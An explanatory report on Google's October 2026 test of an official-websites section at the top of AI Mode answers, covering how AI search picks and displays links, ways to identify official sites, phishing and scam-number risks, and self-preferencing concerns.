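# Google's October 2026 test of an official-websites section in AI Mode

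## What is AI Mode, and how did it show its sources before October 2026?

AI Mode is a conversational search page inside Google Search. A user types a question, a model from Google's Gemini family writes an answer with links to web pages, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Google also shows shorter AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on its ordinary results page. It has changed the look and position of the website links in both many times since 2025. On 15 October 2026, Google vice president Budaraju (2026) announced one round of these changes in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, including a test of a separate section for official websites at the top of some answers.

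### AI Mode and AI Overviews

AI Overviews and AI Mode differ mainly in when they appear. Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems determine that a summary would add something to the ordinary results, and many searches don't get one, according to its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*. AI Mode always answers in prose. Google recommends it for questions that need exploration, reasoning or a complex comparison, which used to take several searches. The two may run on different models, so the same question can produce different text and links in each.

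AI Overviews grew out of an opt-in trial that Google unveiled in May 2023. According to PPC Land, a trade news site for marketers, AI Mode began on 5 March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States. Google opened it to all American adults that May and had expanded it to more than 200 countries and territories by October 2025. People reach it through a tab next to Images and Videos, through a button in the search bar, or by asking a follow-up question under an AI Overview. Google often moves these entry points. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) describes a user who found on 30 October 2026 that the button had disappeared from one Chrome session, though AI Mode still worked in others. By 4 November, nobody else had reported this and Google had not commented.

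AI Overviews and AI Mode are also becoming harder to tell apart. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses* that in late August 2026 Google was testing AI Overviews that open as a much fuller answer, with a box for follow-up questions already in place. On Alphabet's October earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Google was merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search into one experience.

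Google's latest user figures are from mid-2026. In June, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reported over 2.5 billion monthly active users for AI Overviews and over one billion for AI Mode. Pichai (2026) repeated the AI Mode figure on 22 July in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Kanchwala's report on the October call, *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, gives no newer count, but cites Pichai as saying that AI Mode queries are about three times longer than traditional ones.

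AI Mode's billion monthly users may not account for a large share of all searches. PPC Land sets the figure beside data from Datos, a firm that tracks what people click on, showing that AI Mode made up less than 0.2% of desktop search events in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. The two numbers could both be right, because a monthly user count normally includes anyone who used the page even once, on any device and in any country, while Datos counted individual US desktop searches. Nobody has reconciled them, so the user count is a poor guide to how much searching happens in AI Mode.

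### From a question to an answer with links

Google's guide to optimizing websites for generative AI features uses the example question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The model first writes a set of related searches, such as "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn", and the system runs them at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. An ordinary search engine would instead look for pages that match the words in the original question. Nick Fox, the Google senior vice president who oversees Search, has spoken of tens, hundreds or even thousands of extra searches for a single request.

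Google then runs each of these searches on its index, a stored catalogue of web pages. The core ranking systems, which also order ordinary search results, pick out relevant and recent pages. AI systems go through the information on those pages, and the model uses it to write the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. It is meant to keep the model from relying only on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong.

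How AI Mode retrieves pages is disputed. PPC Land reports that experiments by the agency DEJAN suggested AI Mode uses FastSearch, a faster and less accurate retrieval system, instead of the fully ranked index. Google has not confirmed this. If DEJAN is right, the pages behind an AI Mode answer could be somewhat worse than the top results of an ordinary search for the same words.

Finally, Google adds clickable links to pages that support the answer. The system looks for more supporting pages while the model is still writing, which Google says lets an AI answer show a wider and more varied set of links than a classic search. A page qualifies if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show it with a snippet, the short extract under an ordinary result. It needs no special code or markup. In June 2026, Google began testing a control that lets some site owners in the United Kingdom keep their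 sites out of AI answers. A site that opts out no longer appears in them, even as a link, and this would apply to government sites too.

This approach suits the lawn question well because weed control has several aspects, no single page covers them all, and it helps the reader to have the advice combined. Fan-out can hinder somebody who needs one particular page, because it adds candidates instead of narrowing them to one.

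### Why people search

Information scientists had a vocabulary for this difference long before AI answers existed. Broder (2002), in *A taxonomy of web search*, divided searches by what the person wants to achieve:

- In a navigational search the person wants to reach a particular site. Somebody who types "Greyhound Bus" probably wants the bus company's home page.
- In an informational search the person wants to learn something from one or more pages, and expects to do nothing further except read. "Scoville heat units", the scale for the hotness of peppers, is one of Broder's examples.
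- In a transactional search the person wants to do something on a website, such as buying a product or downloading a song.

A written answer can completely satisfy an informational search because the person only wants to read, and it matters little whether they do so on Google's page or elsewhere. In a navigational search, the person wants to reach a particular site. Broder observed that such searches usually have only one right result, and that a page one click away from it is acceptable but less desirable. A three-paragraph answer about Greyhound with the company's web address among its links would be roughly equivalent to such a page. In a transactional search, a written answer can explain how to do something, but the person still has to go elsewhere to do it.

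Google added restaurant and event booking to AI Mode in November 2025 and a shopping checkout in January 2026, so the gap is closing for purchases. It remains for tasks that only one body can carry out, like issuing a passport. Some informational searches also depend on a single site. The current fee for a visa fits in one sentence, but a careful applicant will want to see it on the page of the authority that sets and charges it.

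In 2001, Broder measured how common each type of search was at AltaVista, an early search engine. In a pop-up survey with 3,190 valid replies, 24.5% of people said they wanted a specific website they already had in mind. Broder also read 400 queries from the search log and judged 20% to be navigational, 48% informational and 30% transactional. Broder acknowledged that these figures are rough, because only about a tenth of users answered the survey and it is hard to infer intention from a few typed words. The figures are also 25 years old and come from an ordinary search engine. AI Mode, where questions are longer, probably gets a larger share of informational searches. Still, the figures suggest that navigational and transactional searches, which prose serves badly, make up a substantial share of searches.

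Search engines still have to guess what people want. Somebody who types "passport renewal" may want to read about the rules or start the application. Broder expected future search engines to handle this by mixing different kinds of results on one page. A search for "San Francisco", for instance, might bring up direct links to a hotel reservation page, a map and a weather service. The idea of putting a direct link to a task beside general information is therefore much older than AI Mode.

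### How Google changed the links

For much of 2025, links in the text of an AI Mode answer appeared as a small icon. Clicking the icon normally highlighted the matching citations at the right of the page without opening a website, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Hover Style Inline Links* showed on 1 December 2025. Google's *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* describes an earlier test in which links inside the text sent more traffic to publishers' sites.

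On 25 August 2025 Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, announced link carousels, which are rows of link cards that users can scroll through, inside AI Mode answers. Search Engine Journal explained that desktop users could now see several sources partway through an answer, with enough context to choose between them, instead of having to look below the text. The carousels were due to come to phones later. Google added them because, Stein said, people are more likely to click a link when they know more about where it leads. Google was also training its model to predict where in an answer people would want to click out, check where information came from or read more. PPC Land quotes Stein as calling more inline links, which appear on or beside the words of the answer, the company's "long term north star".

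The update that matters most for the later test came on 10 December 2025. In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, Stein and Zaidi (2025) announced more inline links in AI Mode, a new design for them, and "contextual introductions", which are short statements explaining why a link might be helpful to visit. Their example was a search about vintage home decor on a budget. Search Engine Land's *Google updates links in AI Mode and expands Web Guide test* likewise described the introductions as quick notes on why a link might be worth clicking. Search Engine Land had already seen Google test different styles of inline and contextual links in AI Mode, and Google was now rolling some of them out. Users were therefore getting link explanations ten months before Google announced the official-websites section. Stein and Zaidi did not say how Google produces the explanations or how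 many links get one.

By March 2026 Google had announced something similar for both products on desktop. According to the news item *Google's AI Search Results Will Make Links More Obvious*, resting the pointer on an answer's sources opens a pop-up with a list of links, a description of each article and some images. A description differs slightly from a reason to read the article, though the two probably overlap in practice.

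Google announced five more changes on 6 May 2026. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, gave an example of each:

- Many answers now end with suggestions for further reading. Under an answer about green space in cities, the user might find a case study of a stream restoration in Seoul.
- Links from newspapers and magazines to which the user subscribes carry a "Subscribed" label.
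- Answers include previews of what people have written in forums and on social media, with the name of the author or community. A question about photographing the northern lights might bring up advice on exposure time from a photography forum.
- More links stand right next to the text they relate to. In an answer about cycling down the California coast, a link to a touring guide might follow the bullet point about terrain.
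- On desktop, a small preview with the name of the site or the title of the page opens when the user rests the pointer on an inline link.

Budaraju illustrated the preview with the question "where do I go to renew my passport", for which the right destination is a single government page. The preview showed that the link led to the US State Department's page for renewing a passport online. This helps users judge whether a link is genuine, and Budaraju wrote that people may hesitate to click when they are unsure where a link leads. But users had to find the link in the answer and point at it to see the preview, which was not available on phones.

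Later the same month, Google brought Preferred Sources, a setting that lets users choose sites they want to see more often, into both AI products. Links to those sites now carry a "Preferred" label in AI answers. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, which PPC Land dates to 27 May, reported that people had selected more than 345,000 sources and were twice as likely to click through to a source they had selected. People choose sites they already like, so the higher click rate does not isolate the effect of the label. The label also does not indicate whether a site is official. The "Highly Cited" badge, which Google extended to more articles on the ordinary results page at the same time, is more relevant to that question because it marks reporting that many other articles cite.

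The May announcement also introduced link carousels for developing topics. In Google's example, a question about "Super El Niños" returned a little context followed by a prominent row of links. Google reasoned that people who follow a news story often want to read an article, and need only some initial context and a range of options to pick one. The carousels appeared first in AI Overviews and reached AI Mode in late August 2026, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026) reported.

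Some new links opened AI Mode instead of a web page. Schwartz (2026) described them on 22 September, three weeks before the October announcement, in *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages*. They looked like normal links at the bottom of AI Overviews, but they submitted a follow-up question to Google.

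## What did Google announce, and how does the official-websites section work?

The official-websites section, which Google called a test, is one of five changes announced in Budaraju's post of 15 October 2026. It puts links to one or two official websites, each with a short explanation, above the text of an AI answer.

### Which searches bring it up

Google intends the section for searches where only one or two official websites let a person complete a task or find an exact fact. 石井 (2026), in *Google「AI による概要/AI モード」情報源WEBページにアクセスしやすく*, a report on the Japanese technology blog Jetstream, gives official procedures and applications as examples of such tasks. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, writes more loosely that some queries deserve one or two links to the "right web page".

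Whether a search brings up the section depends on how many sites could meet the need, not on how hard the question is. A search about a weedy lawn should not bring it up, because hundreds of gardening sites could help. A search about renewing a driving license should, because a single authority issues the license. The same applies to the filing deadline for a tax return, an exact fact that thousands of pages repeat but only the tax authority sets.

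According to *Google adds more inline links across AI Search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Google described the test as an extension of how it already treats searches for specific websites. Broder calls these navigational searches, where the user supplies the name of the site and Google only has to find the address. The extension is fairly large, because someone who types "renew driving license" has supplied only the task, and Google must work out which organization is responsible for it before it can link to anything. Mistakes would also matter more here, because a user who doesn't know which site is the right one would find it hard to notice a wrong one.

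### What the section contains

The section is short (Schwartz captions Google's screenshot of it "Top One or Two Links") and sits at the top of the response, above the written answer. Each entry has a link to an official page and an explanation of the link.

Google had already begun placing links to recipe sites at the top of AI Mode responses in June 2026, with the creator's name, ratings and number of ingredients, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Puts Recipe Links At Top Of AI Mode Responses*. Those details help users choose when several recipes might suit them. When only one or two official sites exist, users have little to choose between, so the text beside the link has to convince them that it leads to the page they need.

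An explanation could do this by stating what the page offers or why Google picked the site. For a passport renewal, "Check whether you can renew online and start your application" would describe what the page offers, while "The State Department issues US passports" would give a reason for picking the site. One explanation could contain both.

The reports mostly describe the first kind of explanation. Abu-Fadel writes that the section will explain why each link could be useful, and 石井 says nearly the same. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, mentions context on the importance of the links, which is slightly more likely to include who runs the site. None of the three mentions explaining why a link was selected. The safest reading is that Google promised to tell users what a page is useful for, and that some explanations may also name the organization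 responsible for it.

A description of what a page offers does little to help people tell a real passport site from a fake one, because the fake would also offer to renew passports. A statement that the site belongs to the issuing agency would help more, if Google had checked it.

The explanations resemble the introductions Google began adding to AI Mode links in December 2025. The October test is new mainly in where the links appear and in its restriction to official sites.

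### An example

Google's screenshot shows an AI Mode response about an airline refund. Refunds are a good case for allowing a second link. A passenger who booked directly with an airline needs that airline's refund page. If the airline refuses to pay, the passenger may need the regulator that takes complaints, which in the United States is the Department of Transportation. The two official sites do different things, so each link would need its own explanation. If the passenger doesn't name the airline, Google can't tell which refund page to show.

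Passport renewal, which Google used in May 2026 to show off its link previews, is simpler. What follows is an illustration of the October design, and the wording of the entries is invented:

1. An American asks AI Mode, "How do I renew my passport?" Google's systems have to recognize that this is a task and that the State Department is responsible for it.
2. At the top of the response is a link to the State Department's page for online renewal. The explanation beside it reads, "See whether you qualify to renew online, and apply."
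3. There may be a second link, for instance to the department's instructions for people who have to renew by mail.
4. The AI answer follows. It might cover the documents needed, the photo and the usual waiting time, with inline links to the pages that support each point.

People who already know the rules can leave at step 2 without reading the answer, while those unsure whether they qualify can read on and still find the link at the top afterward.

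If the question had been "How much does it cost to renew a passport?", the official link would mainly help people who wanted to check the figure in the answer before paying.

### Where the test runs, and whether it has started

The reports disagree about which products the test covers. 石井 places the section in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gangwar describes a new display in Google's "Search AI experiences" that appears at the top of an AI Mode response. A table in Digital Matters' *More Links in AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) also lists the location as "Search AI experiences", and uses "AI Mode" only for a different test limited to that product. Google therefore probably described the official-websites test in general terms and used AI Mode as an example. It seems clear that the test includes AI Mode. It probably includes AI Overviews too, but the evidence for this is a broad phrase and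 one reporter's reading of it.

The reports also differ on whether the test had begun. Abu-Fadel writes that Google "plans to" place official pages at the top of some responses, which suggests the test had not started. Gangwar writes that Google is testing the display, 石井 writes that it is currently at the test stage, and Digital Matters quotes Google itself as "testing" it. Google's own use of the present tense should count most. Abu-Fadel's article, which an AI system drafted and an editor revised, also calls the feature a test, so "plans to" may be loose wording. The test was most likely running by 15 October. Google gave no start date for it, though it said that another test in the same post had started that week.

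### The rest of the announcement

Only one of the other four changes is a test. Google is showing more inline links in AI Mode and AI Overviews and placing them higher in the text. It is also extending its carousels of news articles to more countries and languages, with a user's Preferred Sources highlighted. The suggested articles at the end of some answers get thumbnail images and a more clickable design. Li (2026) identifies this section as "Dive Deeper" in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*. In the test, the names of creators and publishers on video results in AI Mode become clickable. These names link to a profile page on Google, so a user needs at least one more step to reach the publisher's own site.

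As Digital Matters points out, Google did not name any countries for its test of the official-websites section. It also did not disclose what share of users would see the section. Someone who searches for a passport renewal and finds no official links at the top therefore can't tell whether they are outside the test or Google's systems decided that the search did not qualify. For the same reason, a reporter who ran a few searches would learn very little about how often the section appears.

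Google gave no timetable for finishing or expanding the test, and did not explain how it would judge success. Abu-Fadel quotes only a general promise to "keep refining these experiences based on what works best".

What "best" would mean for this section is unclear. Clicks on the official links are the natural measure for tasks such as renewing a passport, which people have to leave Google to do. Clicks are a poor measure for exact facts, because a user may read the fee in the answer, see the official source above it and be satisfied without clicking. Google could instead count how often people repeat or rephrase a search, but people stop searching when they give up or settle on a wrong page, as well as when they find the right one. The most relevant outcome is whether people finish the task on the right site, which Google may not be able to see. Google did not publish click data for any of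 the new link placements.

### The December card for navigational searches

Seven weeks later, a similar-looking feature appeared in AI Mode. A search for "Apple" showed a card for the company's website that looked like the first listing on an ordinary results page, with smaller links to pages within the site. An AI answer sometimes followed the card. Sachin Patel noticed the feature first and wrote about it for the trade site Search Engine Watch. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode Navigational Site Feature* that Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, confirmed on 4 December 2026 that Google had just rolled it out.

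Rajan Patel wrote that the idea was to show a response with further context below it, so Google did not intend the card to appear alone. He offered to find out whether the missing answers were a bug or "just some non-determinism", meaning that the system can produce different results for the same search. According to Google's help page, AI Mode also sometimes shows a set of web links instead of an answer when it has low confidence in the quality of a response. That seems an unlikely explanation for a search as easy as "Apple", and Patel did not suggest it.

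The two designs compare as follows:

| | Official-websites section (October) | Navigational site feature (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical search | A task or exact fact found on one or two official sites | The name of a company or site, such as "Apple" |
| Product | AI search features generally; Google's example is from AI Mode | AI Mode |
| Links | One or two official pages | One site, plus links to pages within it |
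| Accompanying text | An explanation of why each link is useful | A card in the style of an ordinary search listing |
| Below the links | The AI answer | An AI answer, sometimes missing |
| Status | Test | Rolled out |

Most of the differences follow from the type of search. Somebody who types "Apple" already knows which company they want, so they don't need an explanation of why its website is useful. Links to different parts of the site are more helpful, because the one word doesn't show whether the person wants to buy a phone or get one repaired. A passport applicant has already stated the task and wants the exact page for it, so a card for the State Department's whole website would leave them with more searching to do.

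A missing answer also affects the two groups differently. The card alone is enough for someone who only wanted to reach Apple's site, but not for someone who wanted to read about the company. An official link without an answer would be a bigger problem for a passport applicant who doesn't yet know whether they can renew online.

Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For Brands Move To Right Column*, reported on 2 November that Google had also moved AI Overviews for many brand searches on its ordinary results page, from the top or middle of the main results to the right-hand column.

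No source connects the December card to the October test. Schwartz's article does not mention the test, and neither does Rajan Patel's statement. The closest link is Google's remark in October that the official-websites section extends its approach to searches for specific websites. The card is part of that approach, but it reached AI Mode only after the test that was supposed to extend that approach. Google may have meant its ordinary results page, where a company's own site has long come first in a search for the company's name. The card's release is therefore weak evidence about the fate of the October section, which has to choose a site that the user hasn't named, a harder task.

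## How can a search engine tell which website is official?

Google does not appear to have disclosed how the official-websites section chooses sites. Abu-Fadel lists several things Google left out of the announcement, and neither that article nor Gangwar's describes a selection method. The only clue is Google's remark that the test extends its approach to searches for specific websites, which suggests the section builds on Google's existing systems. Some of those systems are publicly known, but nothing shows which ones the test uses.

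To pick a link for "How do I renew my passport?", a search engine has to work out which organization is responsible, which website belongs to that organization, and which page on the site answers the question. The known methods are mostly good at matching an organization with its website, but they help less with deciding which organization is responsible.

### Known ways to match an organization with its site

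A search engine can look the address up in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and organizations. Wikidata, which volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, has an "official website" field. An organization's entry can list several addresses in that field, each with its language and dates of use, and editors can mark one as preferred. Google has had its own Knowledge Graph since 2012, and the interface outside developers use to query it returns an entity's official web address if one is available.

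A lookup gives a definite answer, even for a site that few people visit, but the entry has to be right. Anyone can edit most Wikidata entries, and an address goes out of date when an organization moves its site. The field also usually holds a home page, which for the State Department is several clicks from the passport renewal form. A web address also does not show that the State Department is the agency that issues passports.

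Google also employs thousands of people, called quality raters, to score search results. Their instructions include a category for searches where the user wants a particular website or page. The top score, "Fully Meets", is for a result that would completely satisfy almost everyone making the search, such as a bank's own site when somebody types the bank's name. Raters also have to find out who is responsible for a site, and they give the lowest quality score to pages that impersonate another organization.

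Google uses the scores to judge whether a change to its ranking systems has improved the results, not to move individual pages up or down directly. The instructions therefore define a good answer to a navigational query without giving the software a way to find it. They could still matter to the October test, because raters could use them to check a sample of the links in the section.

Users' past clicks are a third kind of evidence. Testimony in the US Justice Department's antitrust suit against Google revealed a ranking system called NavBoost, which raises pages that earlier searchers clicked on. If most people who search for "Wells Fargo login" choose the bank's own page, that page will tend to stay on top. Rand Fishkin, a search marketing veteran, wrote on SparkToro in 2024 that NavBoost separates clicks by country, state or province, and phone or desktop. Where Google has too little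 data for a region, it may apply the same click data everywhere.

Clicks work best for short searches that thousands of people have already made. AI Mode's questions are longer and more varied, so many of them will have little or no click history. Query fan-out, which produces shorter searches from a question, could help, since other people have probably typed some of those searches. A more basic problem is that clicks measure popularity, not whether a site is official. A private company that charges for help with a government form may attract plenty of clicks, especially from people who don't realize it's private.

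The most direct evidence that Google has kept data on official pages comes from internal documentation for one of its programming interfaces, which an automated process at Google exposed in March 2024. Fishkin and Mike King of the agency iPullRank published analyses of it that May. In the documentation, Google describes a record called OfficialPagesOfficialKey, which works as the key for "official pages data". A key is what a program uses to look something up, and this one consists of a search query, a country and a language.

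With a key like this, Google could look up "royal caribbean", the United States and English, and retrieve any pages stored as official for that combination. A page would then be official for a particular search in a particular country, so the same words typed elsewhere could lead to a different page. The query must first be put in a standard form, with punctuation removed and Chinese, Japanese and Korean text split into words. A companion record from Google, OfficialPagesQuerySet, holds a list of these keys. The list's purpose is undocumented, but it may exist because one page can be official for many searches.

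It also leaves out how a page gets into the data, whether people or software put it there, and whether Google still uses the data. NavBoost comes up only in a note on text formatting, which is not evidence that clicks decide which pages are official. Google responded to the leak by warning against conclusions drawn from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information", according to CXOToday's *Google Confirms Rankings Doc Leak*. Google added that it tries to protect its results from manipulation, which may also be why it has disclosed so little about the October test. If people who make fake sites knew exactly what made a site count as official, they would try to meet those criteria.

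Fishkin's post mentions two other relevant Google practices. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google used whitelists of sites that could appear high in the results for related searches. A similar list would be practical for passports, taxes and driving licenses, where the authorities are few and rarely change, but a list covering every company in the world would be impractical. Google also penalizes domain names that exactly match a general search, such as milwaukee-homes-for-sale.net. Anybody can register a name like that, so it is poor evidence of who runs the site. Restricted domains are better evidence, since only verified government bodies in the United States can register a .gov address. However, some of them also use other addresses, such as usps.com, the Postal Service's main site.

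Each method has a different weakness, so it would be sensible to require that several of them point to the same website. For example, a volunteer can change a Wikidata entry in a minute but would find it much harder to change which site a million people click on.

### What a wrong link costs

A wrong link can do more harm when someone wants to log in, pay or apply than when they want to read about weeds. A poor article wastes a few minutes, but a fake site can collect a password, a card number or a copy of a passport, and the user may not find out for weeks. Even a wrong site that steals nothing can make an applicant miss a deadline. The layout adds to the risk, because a link at the top of the page in a section for official sites looks as though Google has checked it, and there is at most one other link to compare it with.

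Google needs to be surer that a link is correct when a wrong one would do more harm. Suppose a correct link does the user an amount of good *b*, a wrong link does an amount of harm *c*, and the link is correct with probability *p*. Showing the link helps on average only if *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*). If the harm and the good are equal, as they might roughly be for a gardening article, Google needs to be more than 50% sure. If a wrong login page does 99 times as much harm as the right one does good, Google needs to be more than 99% sure. These numbers are only illustrative, but Google should leave the section out whenever there is real doubt, because the user loses little and still gets the ordinary answer with its inline links.

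The best-known test of how often AI gets such addresses wrong is in Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, from 2025. Netcraft, a security company, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and utilities. The prompts were ordinary requests. In one, the user had lost a bookmark and wanted the login address. In another, the user asked for the official site and wanted to be sure it was the right one. Over several rounds the models produced 131 different hostnames, or full site addresses, on 97 domains:

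- The right brand owned 64 of the domains (66%).
- Another 28 (29%) led nowhere useful, because nobody had registered them or the site was empty or just a placeholder.
- The other five (5%) were the sites of real companies with no connection to the brand.

None of the 97 was a working phishing site by this count, but a criminal could register some of the 28 inactive ones and wait for a chatbot to send visitors. Netcraft considers it impractical for brands to buy all such names in advance, since models will keep generating new ones. Smaller organizations such as credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global companies. Netcraft says this is because the smaller organizations appear less often in training data.

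Netcraft's test is good evidence that chatbots can invent login addresses, but it gives no error rate for AI search in late 2026. Netcraft concludes that over a third of the people who ask a chatbot where to log in could end up on a site that isn't the brand's. This doesn't follow from its figures, because it counted each domain once, however often the models suggested it. Suppose a model gives a bank's real address 95 times and five different wrong ones once each. Five of the six domains would be wrong, but only 5% of the answers would be. The error rate per answer could be well below a third, and Netcraft, which sells services for finding and removing fake sites, did not publish it. The models it tested are also old by now.

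AI Mode should be less prone to this mistake because it retrieves pages from Google's index, and an unregistered domain has no pages to retrieve. But it could still retrieve a fake site that exists. Netcraft reports that when Perplexity, an AI search engine, was asked for the Wells Fargo login address, it listed a phishing page first and the bank's real site further down. The fake was built with Google Sites, a free tool for making web pages, so its address began with sites.google.com. A system that judged pages only by their domain's reputation might have rated it as safe. Netcraft has also found more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages on GitBook, a service for publishing documentation. They target cryptocurrency users, and many imitate product manuals or help pages.

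The documented cases involving Google's own AI answers are mostly about phone numbers. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes two. In one, a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian grocery delivery service, called a support number from an AI Overview. The person who answered asked the customer to share their screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy Instamart offered support only by chat, so any phone number would have been wrong. In the other, Alex Rivlin, a business owner, searched for Royal Caribbean's 24-hour customer service number to book a cruise shuttle. The number in the AI Overview led to a scammer.

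There have been other cases. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to repeated false numbers and to victims who reported financial losses and unauthorized charges, though the summary is AI-generated. According to Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews*, banks and credit unions have warned customers not to trust phone numbers from AI search results. These reports establish that the problem is real but can't show how common it is, because people don't post about the numbers that worked.

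Google reportedly knew about the problem when Android Authority covered Rivlin's case, but the scam was still in the news in March 2026, when Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) summarized a WIRED article on how it works. An undated comparison by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, found Gemini the most accurate model on brands' phone numbers, at 89%, and ChatGPT the least accurate, at 68%. The 36% in the title must come from a different way of counting, since even ChatGPT got only 32% wrong on this measure. The agency also found that Gemini relied heavily on GetHuman.com, an outside directory of customer service contacts, when the brands' own pages would have been the safer source.

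Tom's Guide advises readers to ignore phone numbers in AI Overviews and use the one on the company's official website, which takes an extra click. An official link at the top of the answer would make this advice easier to follow. But a mistake in that link would be more serious, because people would use the link to check everything else.

### Hard cases

Many searches have no single official site, even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Government services with licensed agents are a common example. Many governments have outsourced visa appointments and paperwork to VFS Global, a private company. The government decides on the visa, but the applicant may have to book and pay on the company's site. If the section linked only to the government, the link would be correct, but the applicant might still have to find the company's site. A link to the company alone would look wrong to anyone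 who expected a government address. The section can show both links, which is useful if the explanations make clear which site belongs to the government and which to its contractor.

Other agents are authorized but optional. The State Department, for example, lets registered courier companies submit passport applications for customers, who pay extra for speed or convenience. Listing these companies beside the department in an official-websites section would steer people toward a fee they may not need to pay. A reasonable rule would be to include a private company only if applicants have to use it. The best evidence of such a requirement is a link or instruction on the authority's own site, which a fake agent can't easily obtain.

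A shopper in Belgium may need a brand's Belgian site in French or in Dutch, which is presumably why the leaked key includes both country and language. The method fails when people need something from a country they are not in. If a Brazilian living in Lisbon searches in Portuguese for passport renewal, the user's location, language and neighbors' clicks all point to Portugal's passport service, but the right site is that of the Brazilian consulate. The same thing can happen between US states, since each issues its own driving licenses. AI Mode has an advantage over an ordinary results page here, because people can mention their nationality in a longer question, or the system could ask.

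Two organizations can share a name. For years nissan.com belonged to a small computer business run by Uzi Nissan, and the carmaker, which sued for the address and failed to get it, used nissanusa.com. A system that only matched names with domains would have sent car owners to the computer business. Using past clicks would have fixed this for most people, since far more of them want the carmaker, but it would have hidden the computer business from its own customers.

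"ADA" is harder because no meaning is clearly the main one. The letters can stand for the American Dental Association, the American Diabetes Association or the Americans with Disabilities Act, and each has an official website. Two links can't cover all three. The rest of the question will often show which one is meant, as in "ADA rules for wheelchair ramps". If it doesn't, the section should probably not appear, and the written answer can list the possible meanings. The navigational card that Schwartz reported in December shows only one site, so it could cover only one of them.

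### When Google runs a rival service

So far Google has had no obvious stake in which site counts as official, but it does have one where it competes with the sites it might link to. On 30 October 2026 an X user called Natzir pointed out that every link in AI Mode's answers about flights went to Google Flights, Google's own fare-comparison service. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Only Shows Links To Google Flights*, reported getting the same result over the following weekend for several destinations in the United States and abroad, and had dozens of screenshots. Schwartz called the result biased and expected it to interest the officials who enforce the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

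That law bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favorably than rivals' similar services. In March 2025 the European Commission told Google's parent company, Alphabet, of its preliminary view that Google Search breaks the rule, and gave transport results as one example. Google replied that the changes the Commission wanted would make it harder for people to find what they want and would reduce traffic to European businesses. It has long defended its specialized results as a quicker way for users to get what they need. That is a general defense, and Schwartz's article includes no comment from Google on the flight links.

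AI Mode may also link to Google Flights for a technical reason. If it takes its fares from Google Flights, the links lead to the source. That would not settle whether the links are fair to other fare-comparison sites, which also have fares but got no links. Schwartz's test was informal. The article gives no count of searches and does not compare countries, so it can't show whether users in Europe, where the law applies, see the same thing.

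The finding has only limited bearing on the official-websites section, which Schwartz does not mention. A search for flights to Rome should not trigger that section, because dozens of airlines and travel agencies could meet the need. Google Flights is not the official site of any airline, and mostly sends people elsewhere to book. Schwartz found that AI Mode can point all its links to a Google service when many alternatives exist, so Google's choice of links does not automatically favor outside sites.

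A better test would use searches where another organization is clearly responsible and Google has a related product. Someone who asks how to change a Delta booking needs Delta's site, and someone who asks whether a particular flight is delayed should probably get the airline's or the airport's. If Google Flights appeared in the official-websites section for either search, that would be evidence that Google favors its own products there.

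## Does the section show where an answer came from?

An official link at the top of an AI answer gives users a place to act or check a fact, but it is less clear whether the link also shows where the answer came from. In its one-line description of Budaraju's October post, Google promises "context about sources", but nothing in the reports on the test suggests that the written answer has to draw on the official page above it.

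### What a link can do

A link in an AI answer can do three separate things for the user:

- It can be a destination, where the user goes to renew, pay, book or complain.
- It can name a source, meaning a page that the model drew on when it wrote the answer.
- It can support a statement, meaning that anyone who opens the page will find the statement there.

The official-websites section can link to a page that was not the source of the answer, as in this invented example. Somebody asks AI Mode how to renew a resident's parking permit in a town called Millbrook. The section links to the town council's renewal form, with the explanation "Renew your permit online." The answer underneath reads, "A permit costs $40 a year. Renewals usually take three working days." The model took the price from an old newspaper article and the waiting time from a forum post. The council's form contains neither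 figure.

The link sends residents to the right place to renew. But the council was not a source for the answer, and its form supports neither sentence of the answer. If the price went up to $45 last month, users may find out only when they pay. Some will blame the council, since its link was right above the wrong figure.

A source can also fail to support a statement. If the model had taken only the fact that people can renew online from the council's form, the council would be a source, but the form wouldn't support the $40 price. Conversely, a model might produce the price from its training data, after which the system finds a council page with the same price. That page supports the sentence even though the model never used it.

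Google's systems search for more supporting pages while the model is still generating its answer, so a page found at that stage may have influenced the text or may only match it.

AI Overviews already show some sources without tying them to a sentence. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, compared the links inside 121 AI Overviews with the panel of sources beside them. On average, the panel listed 7.17 pages and the text linked to 5.83, so more than one page per overview appeared only in the panel. In Google's separate Gemini chatbot, a median of 39% of the text had a citation attached. According to the audit, this doesn't establish that the cited pages support those passages, or that the rest of the text has no support.

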